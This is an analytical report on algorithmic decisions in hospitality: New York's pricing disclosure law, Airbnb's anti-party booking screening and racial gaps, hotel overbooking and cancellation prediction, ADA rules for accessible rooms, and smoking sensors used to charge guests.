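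If a hotel omits the notice, a guest can report it to New York's attorney general but cannot sue under the act (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses*, 2026). The attorney general must first send the hotel a letter giving it time to correct the violation. A court can order the hotel to stop and impose a penalty of up to 1,000 dollars per violation only if the violation continues. Under the act, a hotel that adds the notice after the letter pays no penalty, and the guest gets no refund. The FTC's proposal would not give the guest a claim either, since it "does not confer any rights on any person" (last page, quoted by ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026).

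Disclosure may still discourage hotels from using data they would be embarrassed to mention. Guests would benefit more if hotels had to show the price without personal data next to the personalised one. The Brooklyn guest would then see that her data had cost her 25 dollars, and a clerk with permission to change the rate could correct it. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues that the FTC should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers control over how companies use it in pricing.

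Guests are more likely to get refunds under other laws. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* notes that New York's act leaves other state remedies available, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC proposes policy statement on personalized pricing* (2026) describes a growing number of class actions over the use of consumer data to set prices. A guest who joins one may still have to prove that her data raised the price, and the hotel or booking site holds the records she would need.

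## Airbnb's screening of bookings

Companies can also decide whether a guest may book at all by using data about her to predict how she will behave, which is called guest profiling. Airbnb bans disruptive parties, and its software screens bookings for signs that a guest is planning one. Without screening, hosts would make the choice, and a 2015 field experiment found that they accepted guests with distinctively Black names less often than guests with distinctively white names. It is hard to judge whether the software chooses more fairly, because nobody learns what a blocked guest would have done.

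### What happens when a guest tries to book

Suppose a 23-year-old in Dallas wants a three-bedroom house for one night, Saturday 4 July. Her parents and brothers are visiting, and her flat is too small for them. The house is eight miles away, she is booking two days ahead, and she opened her Airbnb account last month.

When the guest in Dallas tries to book, the software assesses the reservation, her account history, the listing and the topics of her messages with the host, according to Airbnb's help page on screening. Good Morning America's *Airbnb says it's deploying AI technology to stop Halloween parties* (2025) quotes the company's examples of risk signals: length of stay, distance from the guest's location, property type and booking timing, including last-minute requests. ConsumerAffairs' *Airbnb steps up anti-party efforts ahead of busy July 4 holiday weekend* adds positive reviews,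 account age and whether the stay falls on a holiday or weekend. She looks risky on almost all of these.

The help page describes three ways in which the software may intervene. If it finds no problem, the booking takes its normal course.

| Result | What happens | Who can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The booking goes through, or goes to the host for approval | The host, if she approves requests herself |
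| Warning | The guest must acknowledge the rules against disruptive gatherings | The guest, who can go ahead or give up |
| Review | An Airbnb agent looks at the reservation | The agent |
| Rejection | Airbnb blocks the booking and suggests other stays, such as private rooms or hotels | Nobody, unless the guest contacts Airbnb |

When Airbnb's software rejects a booking, it decides in the host's place. Hosts who approve requests themselves can still refuse a guest whom the software has let through, but the help page describes no way for a host to accept a guest whom the software has rejected, even one the host has known for years.

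A guest whose booking is rejected may not learn why. An older Airbnb help page, *Ja rezervāciju neizdevās pabeigt* ("If your reservation couldn't be completed"), lists identity checks, party prevention and payment problems among the possible reasons, but leaves the guest to find out which applies. A guest who suspects a mistake can contact Airbnb, but the screening page does not explain who will look at her complaint or how soon. If her stay is two days away, a slow answer is as bad as a refusal, even if the law gives her a right to human review.

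The system assesses "hundreds of signals", according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Deploys AI to Prevent Disruptive Parties at Rented Homes*, but Airbnb has named only about a dozen. It has not published how much each one counts or how high a risk has to be before the software blocks a booking. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an organiser who knew the exact limits could book three nights instead of two and hold the party anyway. Airbnb has also not disclosed the system's error rate or the share of complaints that succeed, although neither figure would help anyone plan a party.

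### How many people Airbnb turns away

Airbnb usually publishes the figures for a holiday weekend a year later, when it announces its next measures, so its 2026 announcements contain figures for 2025. Over the July 4 weekend that year, it blocked or redirected more than 20,000 people in the United States who tried to book entire homes, according to Airbnb's *Our anti-party system returns for July 4 weekend*. *Rolling out our anti-party system for Memorial Day weekend* gives a figure of nearly 11,000 for that holiday. At Halloween, the company turned away more than 23,500 people in the United States and nearly 3,000 in Canada, according to *Cracking down on parties this Halloween weekend*.

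The Halloween figures have fallen sharply. Scripps News' *Why you might be blocked from booking an Airbnb this Halloween* reports that they were about 38,000 and 6,300 a year earlier. In Texas, the number dropped from about 11,000 in 2022 to 3,230 in 2025. These declines could mean that fewer people are trying to book party houses, that the software has become better at leaving innocent guests alone, or that Airbnb has decided to tolerate more risk.

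Airbnb's *How we're working to reduce the risk of disruptive parties this Halloween* also reports that the rate of party reports has fallen by over 50 percent since the company introduced its global party ban in August 2020. But most of that fall seems to have come early. In its announcement for Halloween 2023, Airbnb had already claimed a 55 percent drop over two years, and it wrote only that the ban had "correlated" with the drop. If those two years began with the ban, they ended about when the current screening system reached North America, in August 2022. An older system for guests under 25 was already running, so screening may still have contributed to the drop.

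The starting point was also unusual, because Airbnb announced the ban in the first summer of the pandemic, when many bars and clubs were shut. Airbnb complained at the time that some people had taken "bar and club behavior to homes", according to PYMNTS. Some of those parties would have moved back once bars and clubs reopened.

A trial in Australia provides more direct evidence about the software. Reports of unauthorised gatherings fell by 33 percent, according to Fortune (2022). Even if the software caused the whole reduction, the figure does not show how many harmless guests it turned away, since randomly rejecting a third of all bookings would also prevent about a third of the parties.

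### The missing outcomes

Airbnb can count the parties its software misses, at least those that a neighbour or the host reports, but not the guests it wrongly rejects, because a blocked booking leaves no stay to observe. If the software blocks the guest in Dallas, who is planning a family dinner, the result is a false positive, a booking flagged wrongly. Airbnb's records, however, show only that it stopped a high-risk booking.

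If the software always blocks new local guests on holiday weekends, it gets no further data on how they behave, so it cannot learn that most would have behaved well.

Airbnb could estimate how often it wrongly blocks bookings by letting a small random share of flagged bookings go ahead. Suppose the software flags 20,000 bookings over a holiday weekend, and Airbnb picks 1,000 of them by lottery and treats them like any other booking. If 30 of them lead to reported parties, the rate among flagged bookings is about 3 percent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. By blocking the other 19,000 bookings, the software would then have prevented about 570 reported parties and wrongly blocked about 18,430 bookings.

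If a test showed that 3 percent of the bookings Airbnb's software blocked would have led to a party report, those bookings would be about 50 times as risky as the average US reservation in 2025, when around 0.06 percent led to one. But because parties are so rare, the software would still be wrong about 97 of every 100 people it blocked. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much property damage and disturbed neighbors matter compared with a family having to book a hotel instead. Nobody can make that comparison without the test results.

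The test would allow some parties, 30 in this example, to which the neighbours had not agreed. Airbnb could limit the damage by using only homes whose hosts volunteer and have one of the noise sensors it offers, and by paying for any harm. The results would then apply best to similar homes. The hosts should not know which guests the software had flagged, since a host who expects trouble may prevent it or be quicker to report it.

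Even without a lottery, Airbnb has some evidence of how risky the blocked bookings are. Bookings just under the limit go ahead, and the share that lead to parties gives some idea of the risk just above it. Airbnb also tightens its screening for holidays, so some bookings that it would block on July 4 presumably go through on an ordinary weekend in June. Neither comparison is as good as a lottery, because the riskiest bookings never get through and holiday guests may behave differently.

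### EPIC's complaint

EPIC asked the FTC to investigate Airbnb's profiling in February 2020, before the party ban. The group's page on the case, *In re Airbnb*, accuses the company of secretly rating guests' trustworthiness. EPIC bases the accusation on a patent for software that uses sources such as social media posts to assign people traits such as "neuroticism" and "Machiavellianism". The patent also covers adjusting a person's score based on the scores of people they know.

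EPIC's complaint about Airbnb's secrecy is better supported than its inference from a patent about Airbnb's scoring. EPIC itself wrote in a later letter to the FTC, *Supplemental information concerning In re Airbnb complaint* (2022), that little was known about how Airbnb used the technology.

The first of the complaint's two legal arguments is that secret scoring is an unfair practice. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The guest in Dallas could hardly avoid a rejection when she did not know what would trigger it. But the scoring also has benefits, and weighing them against the injuries requires the number of wrongly blocked guests, which nobody has.

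The second argument relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers, including their character and general reputation, in order to supply reports to third parties. If the Act covered Airbnb, guests could ask to see their files, and the company would have to follow reasonable procedures to make the information as accurate as possible.

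EPIC would have to show that Airbnb supplies its assessments to a third party, which is difficult because Airbnb screens bookings for its own platform. Tenant-screening firms sell their reports to landlords, and EPIC's *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* describes how one such firm agreed to pay $4.25 million. Airbnb's hosts might be that third party, but a block that the host never hears about is a poor example of a report.

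EPIC sent its letter on 18 August 2022, two days after Airbnb announced the anti-party system for the United States and Canada. EPIC argued that the signals could stand in for legally protected traits. If the software treats short distances as risky, people from a mainly Black neighbourhood may find it harder to rent homes in certain places. If it treats weekend stays and short trips as risky, it may burden people with little money, who often cannot take time off during the week or pay for a longer stay.

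The argument about distance is plausible but needs data on who gets blocked. The argument about age requires less guesswork, because Airbnb described the new system as a more sophisticated version of an earlier one that focused on guests under 25 without positive reviews who booked locally. EPIC suggested that this could also discriminate against parents of children under 18, whom US housing law protects. This claim is weaker, since the earlier system looked at the guest's age and not at whether she had children.

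The group asked the FTC to make Airbnb publish the system's factors and logic and have the system independently tested for accuracy and effects on civil rights. The tests would be more useful than publishing the logic, because few guests could interpret it and some party organisers could use it to evade the screening.

EPIC's case page includes no reply from Airbnb or action by the FTC. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the matter without announcing it. *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings?*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, credits EPIC with earlier complaints that led to enforcement actions related to companies including Facebook and Google.

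### When hosts choose

An alternative to automated screening is to let hosts decide whom to accept. They know their homes and neighbours and can ask a guest why she needs three bedrooms, but they can also reject her because of her name.

In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky tested whether Airbnb hosts discriminate by race, using 20 guest accounts that differed only in name. Ten had distinctively African American names, ten had distinctively white names, and none had a photo. In July 2015, the researchers messaged about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington. Each host received one message, from a randomly chosen account, asking whether the home was free on a weekend about eight weeks away. Airbnb listed every home as available that weekend.

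Hosts accepted about 50 percent of guests with white names and 42 percent of those with Black names, which made guests with Black names about 16 percent less likely to be accepted. Guests were assigned to hosts at random, so differences between the homes cannot explain the gap. Hosts ignoring some messages as spam does not explain it either, because the difference was in clear acceptances and refusals.

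The gap was about as large for cheap homes as for expensive ones, and for hosts who shared their home as for those who rented out the whole place. It also appeared among hosts with several properties. It largely disappeared among the 29 percent of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest, which suggests that hosts do not all contribute equally to the average gap and that some do not discriminate at all. This result is less certain than the main one because it was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

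Discrimination also cost hosts money. The researchers checked whether the homes later found other guests, and estimated that a typical host lost $65 to $100 in revenue by rejecting someone. This suggests that commercial interest may not be enough to correct a host's prejudice.

Distinctively Black names can also suggest a lower social class, so hosts in the experiment may have reacted to class, race or both. The test accounts had no reviews, and good reviews might have narrowed the gap. However, Edelman and colleagues note that hosts turned down ordinary Airbnb guests about as often as the test accounts. The data are more than ten years old, and Airbnb has changed its booking process since then.

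One alternative is to take away the host's choice. On Expedia, hotels commit in advance to accepting whoever books, so they have little room to reject someone because of a name. Airbnb's nearest equivalent is Instant Book, which lets a guest book without the host's approval.

### Airbnb's measurement of racial gaps

Airbnb itself has measured the racial gap in booking success since 2020 through Project Lighthouse. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb infers how others would perceive a guest's race from the guest's first name and profile photo. It then calculates the booking success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after the guest clicks "Reserve". Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the latest figures, which are for 2023. Airbnb's *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024) lists no later report.

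| US guests | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate, perceived as Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Failure rate, perceived as white | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Between 2021 and 2023, bookings became easier for everyone, and the gap in success rates between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white almost halved in percentage points. The relative disadvantage shrank much less. Guests perceived as Black were 46 percent more likely than white guests to have a booking fail in 2021, and still 37 percent more likely in 2023.

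These gaps are much smaller than the 8-point gap in the experiment, but the experiment tested only hosts' replies to enquiries, whereas Airbnb's rate includes Instant Book, where the host makes no decision. Skift notes that hosts have discretion to turn guests away when they handle booking requests. If 70 percent of attempts used Instant Book and showed no gap, an overall gap of 1.4 points would mean a gap of almost 5 points among the requests that hosts decide.

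Airbnb credits part of the improvement to wider access to Instant Book and part to reminders that make hosts less likely to leave requests unanswered. The company had earlier stopped showing hosts a guest's profile photo until they accepted the booking, but it found that this only slightly reduced the gap. This is probably because hosts can discriminate by name alone, as they did in the experiment.

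### How screening changes discrimination

The anti-party software does little to stop prejudiced hosts from discriminating. Hosts who approve requests themselves can still reject any guest the software lets through, without having to admit why. Instant Book does much more because it confirms bookings without the host's approval. Screening may help indirectly if it makes nervous hosts feel safe enough to turn on Instant Book.

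The screening software can also pass on discrimination that began with people. Airbnb found in 2022 that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews than those perceived as white or Asian. The software counts positive reviews in a guest's favour. A host who rejects a guest because of her name also deprives her of a possible review, and the software may then treat her as a greater risk when she tries to book another home. This gap in reviews is better evidence of a proxy for race than anything in EPIC's letter. Airbnb has since made it easier for guests' travelling companions to receive reviews, which should reduce the problem.

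Party reports could introduce another bias if the software learns from them. If neighbours are quicker to complain about a barbecue with Black guests than about an equally loud one with white guests, the software would learn to rate Black guests as riskier, even without data on their race.

Screening adds a disadvantage for young, new and local guests that is more uniform than any host's prejudice. In the experiment, a guest with a Black name would have needed about 2.4 enquiries on average to be accepted, compared with 2 for a guest with a white name. That is unfair, but another host might accept her. Most of the Dallas guest's risk signals stay the same from one listing to the next, so the software may block her from every similar house in the city that night.

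A guest whose booking is rejected can still book hotel rooms, so the rejection is mostly an inconvenience if she is visiting family. But a mother who has fled a fire or a violent partner with her children may also need a nearby home at short notice for a night or two, and for them a rejection is a critical decision. An Airbnb agent with the authority to approve the booking could help by asking why she needs it. The agent would also see her name, so Airbnb would have to check agents' decisions for the same bias found in hosts' decisions.

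It remains unknown whether the software treats racial groups differently. The Project Lighthouse figures cover only "eligible" guests, and the 2024 update does not explain whether that includes people the anti-party system blocked. Airbnb already collects data on perceived race, which it analyses only in aggregate, and could use it in the same way to publish the share of each group that the software blocks. If Airbnb also let through a random sample of flagged bookings, it could compare how often they led to parties. A lower rate among flagged Black guests than among flagged white guests would suggest that the software flags Black guests too readily.

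## Overbooked hotels: who gets a room

Many hotels accept more bookings than they have rooms because some guests cancel or never turn up. If too many guests come, the hotel has to walk someone, which means sending a guest with a confirmed reservation to another hotel. Software can set the number of extra bookings weeks in advance, but the choice of whom to walk comes late in the evening, when few staff are on duty.

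### Why hotels oversell

A hotel loses a night's income from every room that stays empty. Antonio, de Almeida and Nunes (2019), in *An Automated Machine Learning Based Decision Support System*, point out that free cancellation leaves the hotel with all the risk, since it must keep a room for every guest who comes and bear the cost of those who don't. They cite earlier research in which 20 percent of all hotel bookings were cancelled, and 60 percent at airport and roadside hotels.

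Hotels can protect themselves with non-refundable rates, but they have to discount these, and strict terms put some guests off. A hotel that overbooks has to find another room for any guest it turns away, and that guest may like the other hotel better and never come back.

No-shows and last-minute cancellations are the main problem, because a hotel can resell a room that a guest cancels a month ahead. In *Will They Come or Not*, Chalupa, Petricek and Koklarova (2026) analysed 33,263 reservations at a hotel in central Prague. Guests cancelled 20.4 percent of them, but only 2 percent were no-shows. The no-show rate was 2.5 percent for bookings through online travel agencies and 0.5 percent for those through tour operators.

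### How software predicts cancellations

Prediction software compares each new booking with thousands of old ones whose outcome the hotel knows. Typical inputs are how far ahead the guest booked, the price, the length of stay and the booking channel.

Antonio and colleagues built such a system for two four-star hotels in Portugal, one in a resort and one in a city, each with more than 200 rooms. They used booking records from July 2015 to August 2017. Every night the system trained a new model, which replaced the old one only if it had done better over the past week. Staff could see the expected demand for each future night, minus the bookings the system expected guests to cancel.

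The system classified more than 84 percent of test bookings correctly, but the researchers already knew the outcomes of those bookings. Its results for future arrivals were weaker. Of the bookings it flagged every day until arrival, guests cancelled 50 percent at the resort hotel and 57 percent at the city hotel, so about half of the guests who looked least reliable came after all. The cancellation rates might have been somewhat higher if staff had not contacted some of these guests to try to keep their bookings.

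Such errors matter less if the hotel only wants to know how many guests will come, because guests wrongly flagged as likely to cancel partly offset those whose cancellations the software missed. They matter much more if a clerk gives away a particular guest's room because the software flagged her.

According to the study's abstract, the system reduced cancellations by 37 percentage points, but the study's controlled comparison does not support this. The researchers hid the details of half the new bookings from the hotels. The cancellation rate in the half that staff could see was only 0.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff had acted on only about 5 percent of bookings, so the test was too small to rule out a real benefit for the guests they contacted.

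A model can also have high accuracy but improve little on a simple guess. Chalupa and colleagues report that their model classified 89.9 percent of the Prague reservations correctly, but they estimate its error rate at 18.4 percent, which implies an accuracy of about 82 percent. Someone who predicted that every guest would come would have been right 78 percent of the time.

Some patterns in hotel data come from how hotels record bookings. In Prague, guests who booked directly appeared to cancel 46 percent of their reservations, far more than any other group. Staff had been entering every enquiry as a provisional reservation, which the system marked as cancelled if the customer never confirmed. Without these entries, the rate was 4.9 percent. Similarly, the Portuguese hotels' system recorded every guest as Portuguese until someone corrected the entry at check-in, so guests who cancelled remained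 listed as Portuguese. Antonio and colleagues noticed this and removed nationality from the model, which would otherwise have wrongly rated Portuguese guests as more likely to cancel.

The same caution applies to advice based on such patterns. *Bayesian Analysis of Hotel Booking Cancellations* (2025), a study of 5,000 bookings, found far fewer cancellations among guests who had asked for parking, and recommends that hotels encourage such requests. But guests may ask for parking because they are already sure to come, in which case persuading an undecided guest to request it would not make that guest less likely to cancel. The study's advice to set separate overbooking policies for city and resort hotels is sounder, since the baseline cancellation rate was 42 percent for city hotels and 26 percent for resorts.

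Cancellation patterns also change. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Silvestre, Antonio and Carrasco (2026) tested models on 670,343 bookings at four Portuguese hotels. Each hotel had months during the pandemic when guests cancelled every booking. Adding pandemic data improved the models' ability to tell cancelled bookings from kept ones by up to 5 points on a 100-point scale.

### How many bookings to accept

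Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms, and each booking has an 8 percent chance of being a no-show, whatever the other guests do. An empty room loses the hotel 120 euros. Walking a guest (sending them to another hotel) costs it 300 euros for the other room, the taxi and some lost goodwill. If the hotel accepts exactly 100 bookings, an average of eight rooms stay empty, which costs it 960 euros a night.

The hotel can consider extra bookings one at a time. Suppose it has 106 bookings and another guest, who has a 92 percent chance of turning up, asks for a room. If she does turn up, she fills a room that would have been empty as long as at least seven of the other 106 guests stay away, which has a probability of about 75 percent. If fewer stay away, the hotel has to walk someone.

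- Expected gain from the 107th booking: 0.92 × 0.753 × 120 = 83 euros
- Expected loss from the 107th booking: 0.92 × 0.247 × 300 = 68 euros

The hotel should accept the 107th booking but not the 108th, for which the expected gain falls to 70 euros and the expected loss rises to 102 euros.

*Online Advance Admission Scheduling for Services with Customer Preferences* (2018) gives the loss in general form. For the kth booking beyond a capacity of C, it is

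o(k) = D × (1 − p) × P(N ≤ k − 1)

where D is the cost of turning a customer away, p is the no-show probability and N is the number of no-shows among the C + k − 1 customers who have already booked. The loss grows with every extra booking. Like Littlewood's rule, the calculation weighs two mistakes against each other. With 120 euros for an empty room, the hotel should keep accepting bookings as long as

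P(N ≤ k − 1) < 120 / (120 + D)

Setting D at 300 euros counts only the hotel's loss and gives a limit of 28.6 percent. A guest who has to cross an unfamiliar city at midnight or misses a wedding is also harmed. If the hotel puts the total harm at 1,200 euros, the limit falls to 9.1 percent and the best number of bookings falls to 105.

| Bookings accepted | Chance of having to walk anyone | Walked guests in 100 such nights | Empty rooms in 100 such nights |
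|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 800 |
| 105 | 7% | 11 | 351 |
| 107 | 24% | 47 | 203 |

Over 100 such nights, accepting 105 bookings instead of 107 means 36 fewer people are sent to another hotel. It also leaves 148 more rooms empty, which costs the hotel about 490 euros for each person spared. Whether that is worth it is a moral and commercial judgement, which the hotel makes when someone sets D, and that may be months before the night in question. The night manager who has to explain the result to a guest cannot undo it, because the hotel has already accepted 107 bookings.

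Developers make similar judgements. Antonio and colleagues trained their system to treat wrongly flagging a guest as likely to cancel as a worse mistake than missing a cancellation. This makes the software more cautious about declaring rooms free. A hotel that buys such a system should ask how heavily it penalises wrong flags, because this affects how many guests the hotel will have to send elsewhere.

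The result also depends heavily on the no-show rate. At the 2 percent found in Prague, the same calculation with 300 euros gives 101 bookings. If the hotel expects 8 percent and takes 107 bookings, but a popular concert lowers the rate to 5 percent, the chance of walking someone rises from 24 to 71 percent. A manager who knows about the concert can lower the booking limit in time. Guests also don't show up independently of one another. One cancelled flight can keep 20 away, and a family with four rooms usually comes or stays home together.

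The hotel can also call guests to ask if they are still coming. *Two-stage Online Reusable Resource Allocation* (Ao, Fu and Simchi-Levi, 2024) models these calls along with guests who walk in without a reservation. In tests that included booking data from hotels in the Algarve, performance changed sharply with the timing of the calls. The paper also proves that, without enough walk-in demand, the gap between any booking policy and a planner with perfect foresight grows in proportion to the number of days. With plenty of walk-ins, a hotel can overbook less because it can still fill empty rooms in the evening.

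### Whom to walk

The overbooking formula uses the same cost for every type of customer, but on the night, the hotel has to choose which guest to turn away. By eleven o'clock most guests are already in their rooms, so it usually chooses among those who haven't arrived.

A hotel could rank these guests by what it would cost to walk them, relying mainly on four facts in its records. A member of the top loyalty tier may take many future stays elsewhere if walked. A guest paying a higher rate brings in more revenue that night. A guest who booked directly may be more likely to return than one who used a booking site. A longer stay can raise the cost of walking a guest, who may need a room elsewhere for every night, but it can also lower the cost by freeing the room for the following nights.

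Suppose a room at another hotel and a taxi there cost 170 euros. A frequent guest stays 20 nights a year, each worth 60 euros in profit, and there is a 25 percent chance that he would stop coming if the hotel sent him elsewhere. The hotel's expected cost of sending him, counting one year of lost profit, is 170 + 0.25 × 20 × 60 = 470 euros. For a first-time guest from a booking site, the expected lost profit may be only 10 euros, for a total of 180, so a hotel that ranks guests by cost would send her away instead.

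| Guest still to arrive | What the records contain | What a night manager could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent guest | Top loyalty tier, 210 euros, booked directly, one night | He has a car and would gladly move in exchange for a free night |
| First-time guest | No status, 95 euros, booking site, one night | Her flight was four hours late, and her small son has a fever |
| Business traveller | No status, 140 euros, booked directly, four nights | His meeting starts in the hotel at eight in the morning |

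The first-time guest costs the hotel least to send elsewhere and would probably suffer most. The late hour puts her at risk of losing her room and also makes another hotel harder to reach. The night manager can see the child, and can also call the frequent guest to ask if he would move, but only if she has a few minutes, a list of nearby hotels with free rooms, and permission to offer a free night.

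Ranking guests by the hotel's own costs can also lead it to walk more of them, mostly those with no status and a cheap room. If the hotel always walks guests who cost it 180 euros, it can put 180 instead of 300 into the overbooking calculation. The best number of bookings then rises to 108, and the chance of having to walk someone rises to 36 percent.

But a night manager may also choose badly. She may send away whoever seems least likely to make a scene, or she may be prejudiced, as some Airbnb hosts were. A ranking is more consistent and easier to check. A sensible arrangement would have the software list the guests, excluding those with a known medical need or young children, and have the manager look for a volunteer before sending anyone away against their will.

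The evidence that software predicts cancellations is much stronger than the evidence that it chooses which guests to walk. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) describes a 26-room hotel's customers by loyalty tier, booking channel and search history, among other things, so researchers do consider these data relevant. But the paper concerns revenue management in general and does not rank guests for walking. Antonio and colleagues' system predicted cancellations and left the hotel's response to its staff. A supplier who claims that its product picks the right guest to walk should be able to show what happened to the guests it picked, as well as what the hotel saved.

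### Upgrades

The same ranking can decide who gets a better room. A hotel with 60 standard rooms and 40 superior ones may sell 64 standard rooms for a night when it expects only 36 superior guests. If everyone comes, four guests move up and the hotel doesn't have to send anyone elsewhere. A ranking by value to the hotel would give the upgrades to the highest-ranked guests. A mistake does little harm, since a guest who misses an upgrade still has the room she paid for. Upgrades become critical only when the hotel runs out of better rooms and has to send guests to other hotels.

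At the two Portuguese hotels, software influenced upgrades by predicting which guests were likely to cancel. Management let staff offer these guests discounts, meals and free upgrades at their own discretion. A guest who was certain to come could therefore miss out on an upgrade that went to someone likely to cancel. Guests soon began to bargain, and some who were offered 20 percent off breakfast also asked for free parking. Staff found this slow and expensive, and switched to writing to guests about practical matters, such as arrival times and bed preferences.

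Staff also contacted only guests who had valuable bookings, had left direct contact details and spoke one of five languages. These were reasonable ways to limit their workload, but they had little to do with how likely a guest was to cancel.

### Five hotels in Shanghai

Long before the night of the stay, hotels also influence who gets a room by dividing rooms among groups of customers called rate segments. Each segment, such as loyalty members, direct bookers or online travel agencies, gets a different discount. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested software for dividing rooms among segments at China Lodging Group, a budget chain with about 2,000 hotels (*A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, 2023).

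*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives two reasons why the chain had found the standard method impractical. The method requires a model of demand and cancellations, which was hard to estimate because demand kept changing and booking records leave out customers who found no room. Managers also would not act on an allocation they could not explain.

The designers therefore let the software choose only the average discount, a number managers already used in their own thinking, from 10, 20 or 30 percent. The software divided the 90 days before each stay into ten periods and chose a discount for each, based on the period and the average revenue per room sold so far. Managers could read the whole policy from a table.

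The software used reinforcement learning, trying different discounts and learning from the revenue that followed. It usually chose the discount with the best record. With a probability of 10 percent, it picked one at random, but never more than one step from the best, to limit the harm from a bad experiment.

A conventional optimisation program then divided the rooms. Suppose 40 rooms remain and the average discount may not exceed 20 percent. Members get 10 percent off and travel agency customers 30 percent. A hotel that prefers agency customers, because they bring in new people, can give them 20 rooms and leave 20 for members, while one that prefers members can reserve all 40 for them. Each hotel sets its preference as weights in the program, so here too people's earlier judgement determines who gets a room.

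The pilot ran from March to June 2015 at five of the chain's hotels in Shanghai, which the researchers picked at random from ten candidates. They compared each with a weighted combination of 271 other hotels in the city. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent, a result unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The average room rate rose by 5.9 percent and occupancy by 5.2 percent, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own. The chain adopted the system afterwards.

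Five budget hotels in one city are a small sample. The pilot compared hotels that had the system with hotels that did not, so it could not test whether managers would have rejected a more opaque version. Still, the design shows a practical way to keep managers involved. A manager who sees in a table that the software recommends 20 percent for the coming week can object that a trade fair is about to open. She would find it much harder to object to five separate room quotas with no visible reason. The results do not show how customers fared. A member who finds no room left at her rate may never learn that the hotel reserved the remaining rooms for someone else.

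### Reserved accessible rooms

In the United States, hotels must leave reserved accessible rooms out of these calculations, because a Justice Department regulation under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires them to hold each such room for the guest who reserved it. The reservation rules took effect on 15 March 2012, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2019). LoPresti (2026), in *28 CFR 36.302*, still described them as current in August 2026.

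Under the text, which the disability organisation ILRU reproduces, a hotel must keep its accessible rooms for people with disabilities until it has rented all other rooms of the same type. When someone reserves an accessible room, the hotel must block it, remove it from all reservation systems and hold that specific room for that guest, even if it does not hold specific rooms for other guests.

The last requirement is stricter than the Justice Department's first proposal. Corada's *Requirement to block accessible guest room reservations* describes a draft that would have required hotels to guarantee accessible rooms only to the same extent as other rooms. A hotel that overbooked its ordinary rooms could have argued that it could overbook its accessible ones too. The final version makes more sense, because a guest in a wheelchair may be unable to use the room that another hotel has free late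 at night.

The software applies the rule as a fixed limit, however much the hotel might earn by breaking it. If guests have reserved four accessible rooms in the 100-room hotel, the software must base its overbooking on the other 96. At a cost of 300 euros per walked guest, the calculation gives 103 bookings for those rooms. Adding the four accessible rooms still brings the total to 107, so the rule costs this hotel very little.

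The rule also limits the night manager's discretion. If an accessible room is still unreserved after the hotel has rented every other room of that type, she can give it to the mother with the feverish child. If a guest on her way from the airport has reserved it, the manager has to find the family a different room.

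## Smoking charges based on room sensors

Some American hotels put air sensors in non-smoking rooms and charge guests from $250 to more than $560 after an alert, according to Consumers' Checkbook. An employee can check the room after a smoking alert, whereas nobody can find out what a guest would have done if Airbnb had not blocked the booking. In several disputed smoking cases, no employee checked the room.

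### What the sensors measure

The trade publication Hospitality Upgrade (2024) describes two kinds of sensor that hotels can choose between. The first measures pollutants in the air, usually fine particles and volatile organic compounds, a large group of gases that come from smoke but also from many sprays and cleaning products. The sensor itself cannot distinguish tobacco from marijuana. Software compares how high the readings peak and how quickly they fall with the typical patterns of cigarettes, marijuana and vapes. It labels a close enough match as smoking, so something else that produces a similar pattern can get the same label.

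The second kind reacts to particular molecules, such as nicotine, so hair spray or cooking is less likely to set it off. FreshAir, one of the main suppliers, sells sensors based on research at Dartmouth College. According to its user manual, the sensors respond only to burning tobacco and marijuana, not to hair spray, incense, showers or e-cigarettes.

Even a sensor that correctly detects nicotine can lead to a charge against the wrong person. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the original Dartmouth device also detected thirdhand smoke, the residue that smoking leaves behind. At the Venetian in Las Vegas, a couple was charged $566.90 after an alert at 11:52 pm. They had just walked through the casino's "clouds of smoke", and nobody established whether smoke on their clothes had caused the alert.

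Rest, formerly NoiseAware, makes the sensor in most of the disputes below. The company describes it as an air quality sensor whose algorithms identify burnt or vaporised substances, so the sensor appears to be of the first kind.

### From an alert to a charge

FreshAir's *Steps for Receiving and Responding to Smoking Alerts* recommends that an employee inspect the room after an alert and record what she finds before the hotel charges a fee, often $500 or more. The alert gives the room number and time, and usually reaches the front desk 10 to 20 minutes after someone starts smoking. In a sample entry in the manual, a hotel officer smells smoke under air freshener and sees a rolled-up towel against the door, which would be good evidence even without the sensor.

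For weaker readings, FreshAir sends a "suspicious event" alert and tells hotels not to act on it until they independently verify the smoking. It treats a full alert as "absolute evidence" and recommends inspection mainly to stop the smoking and avoid an argument at checkout. FreshAir's manual does not tell hotels to drop the charge if an employee finds nothing, although the log has an option for taking no action.

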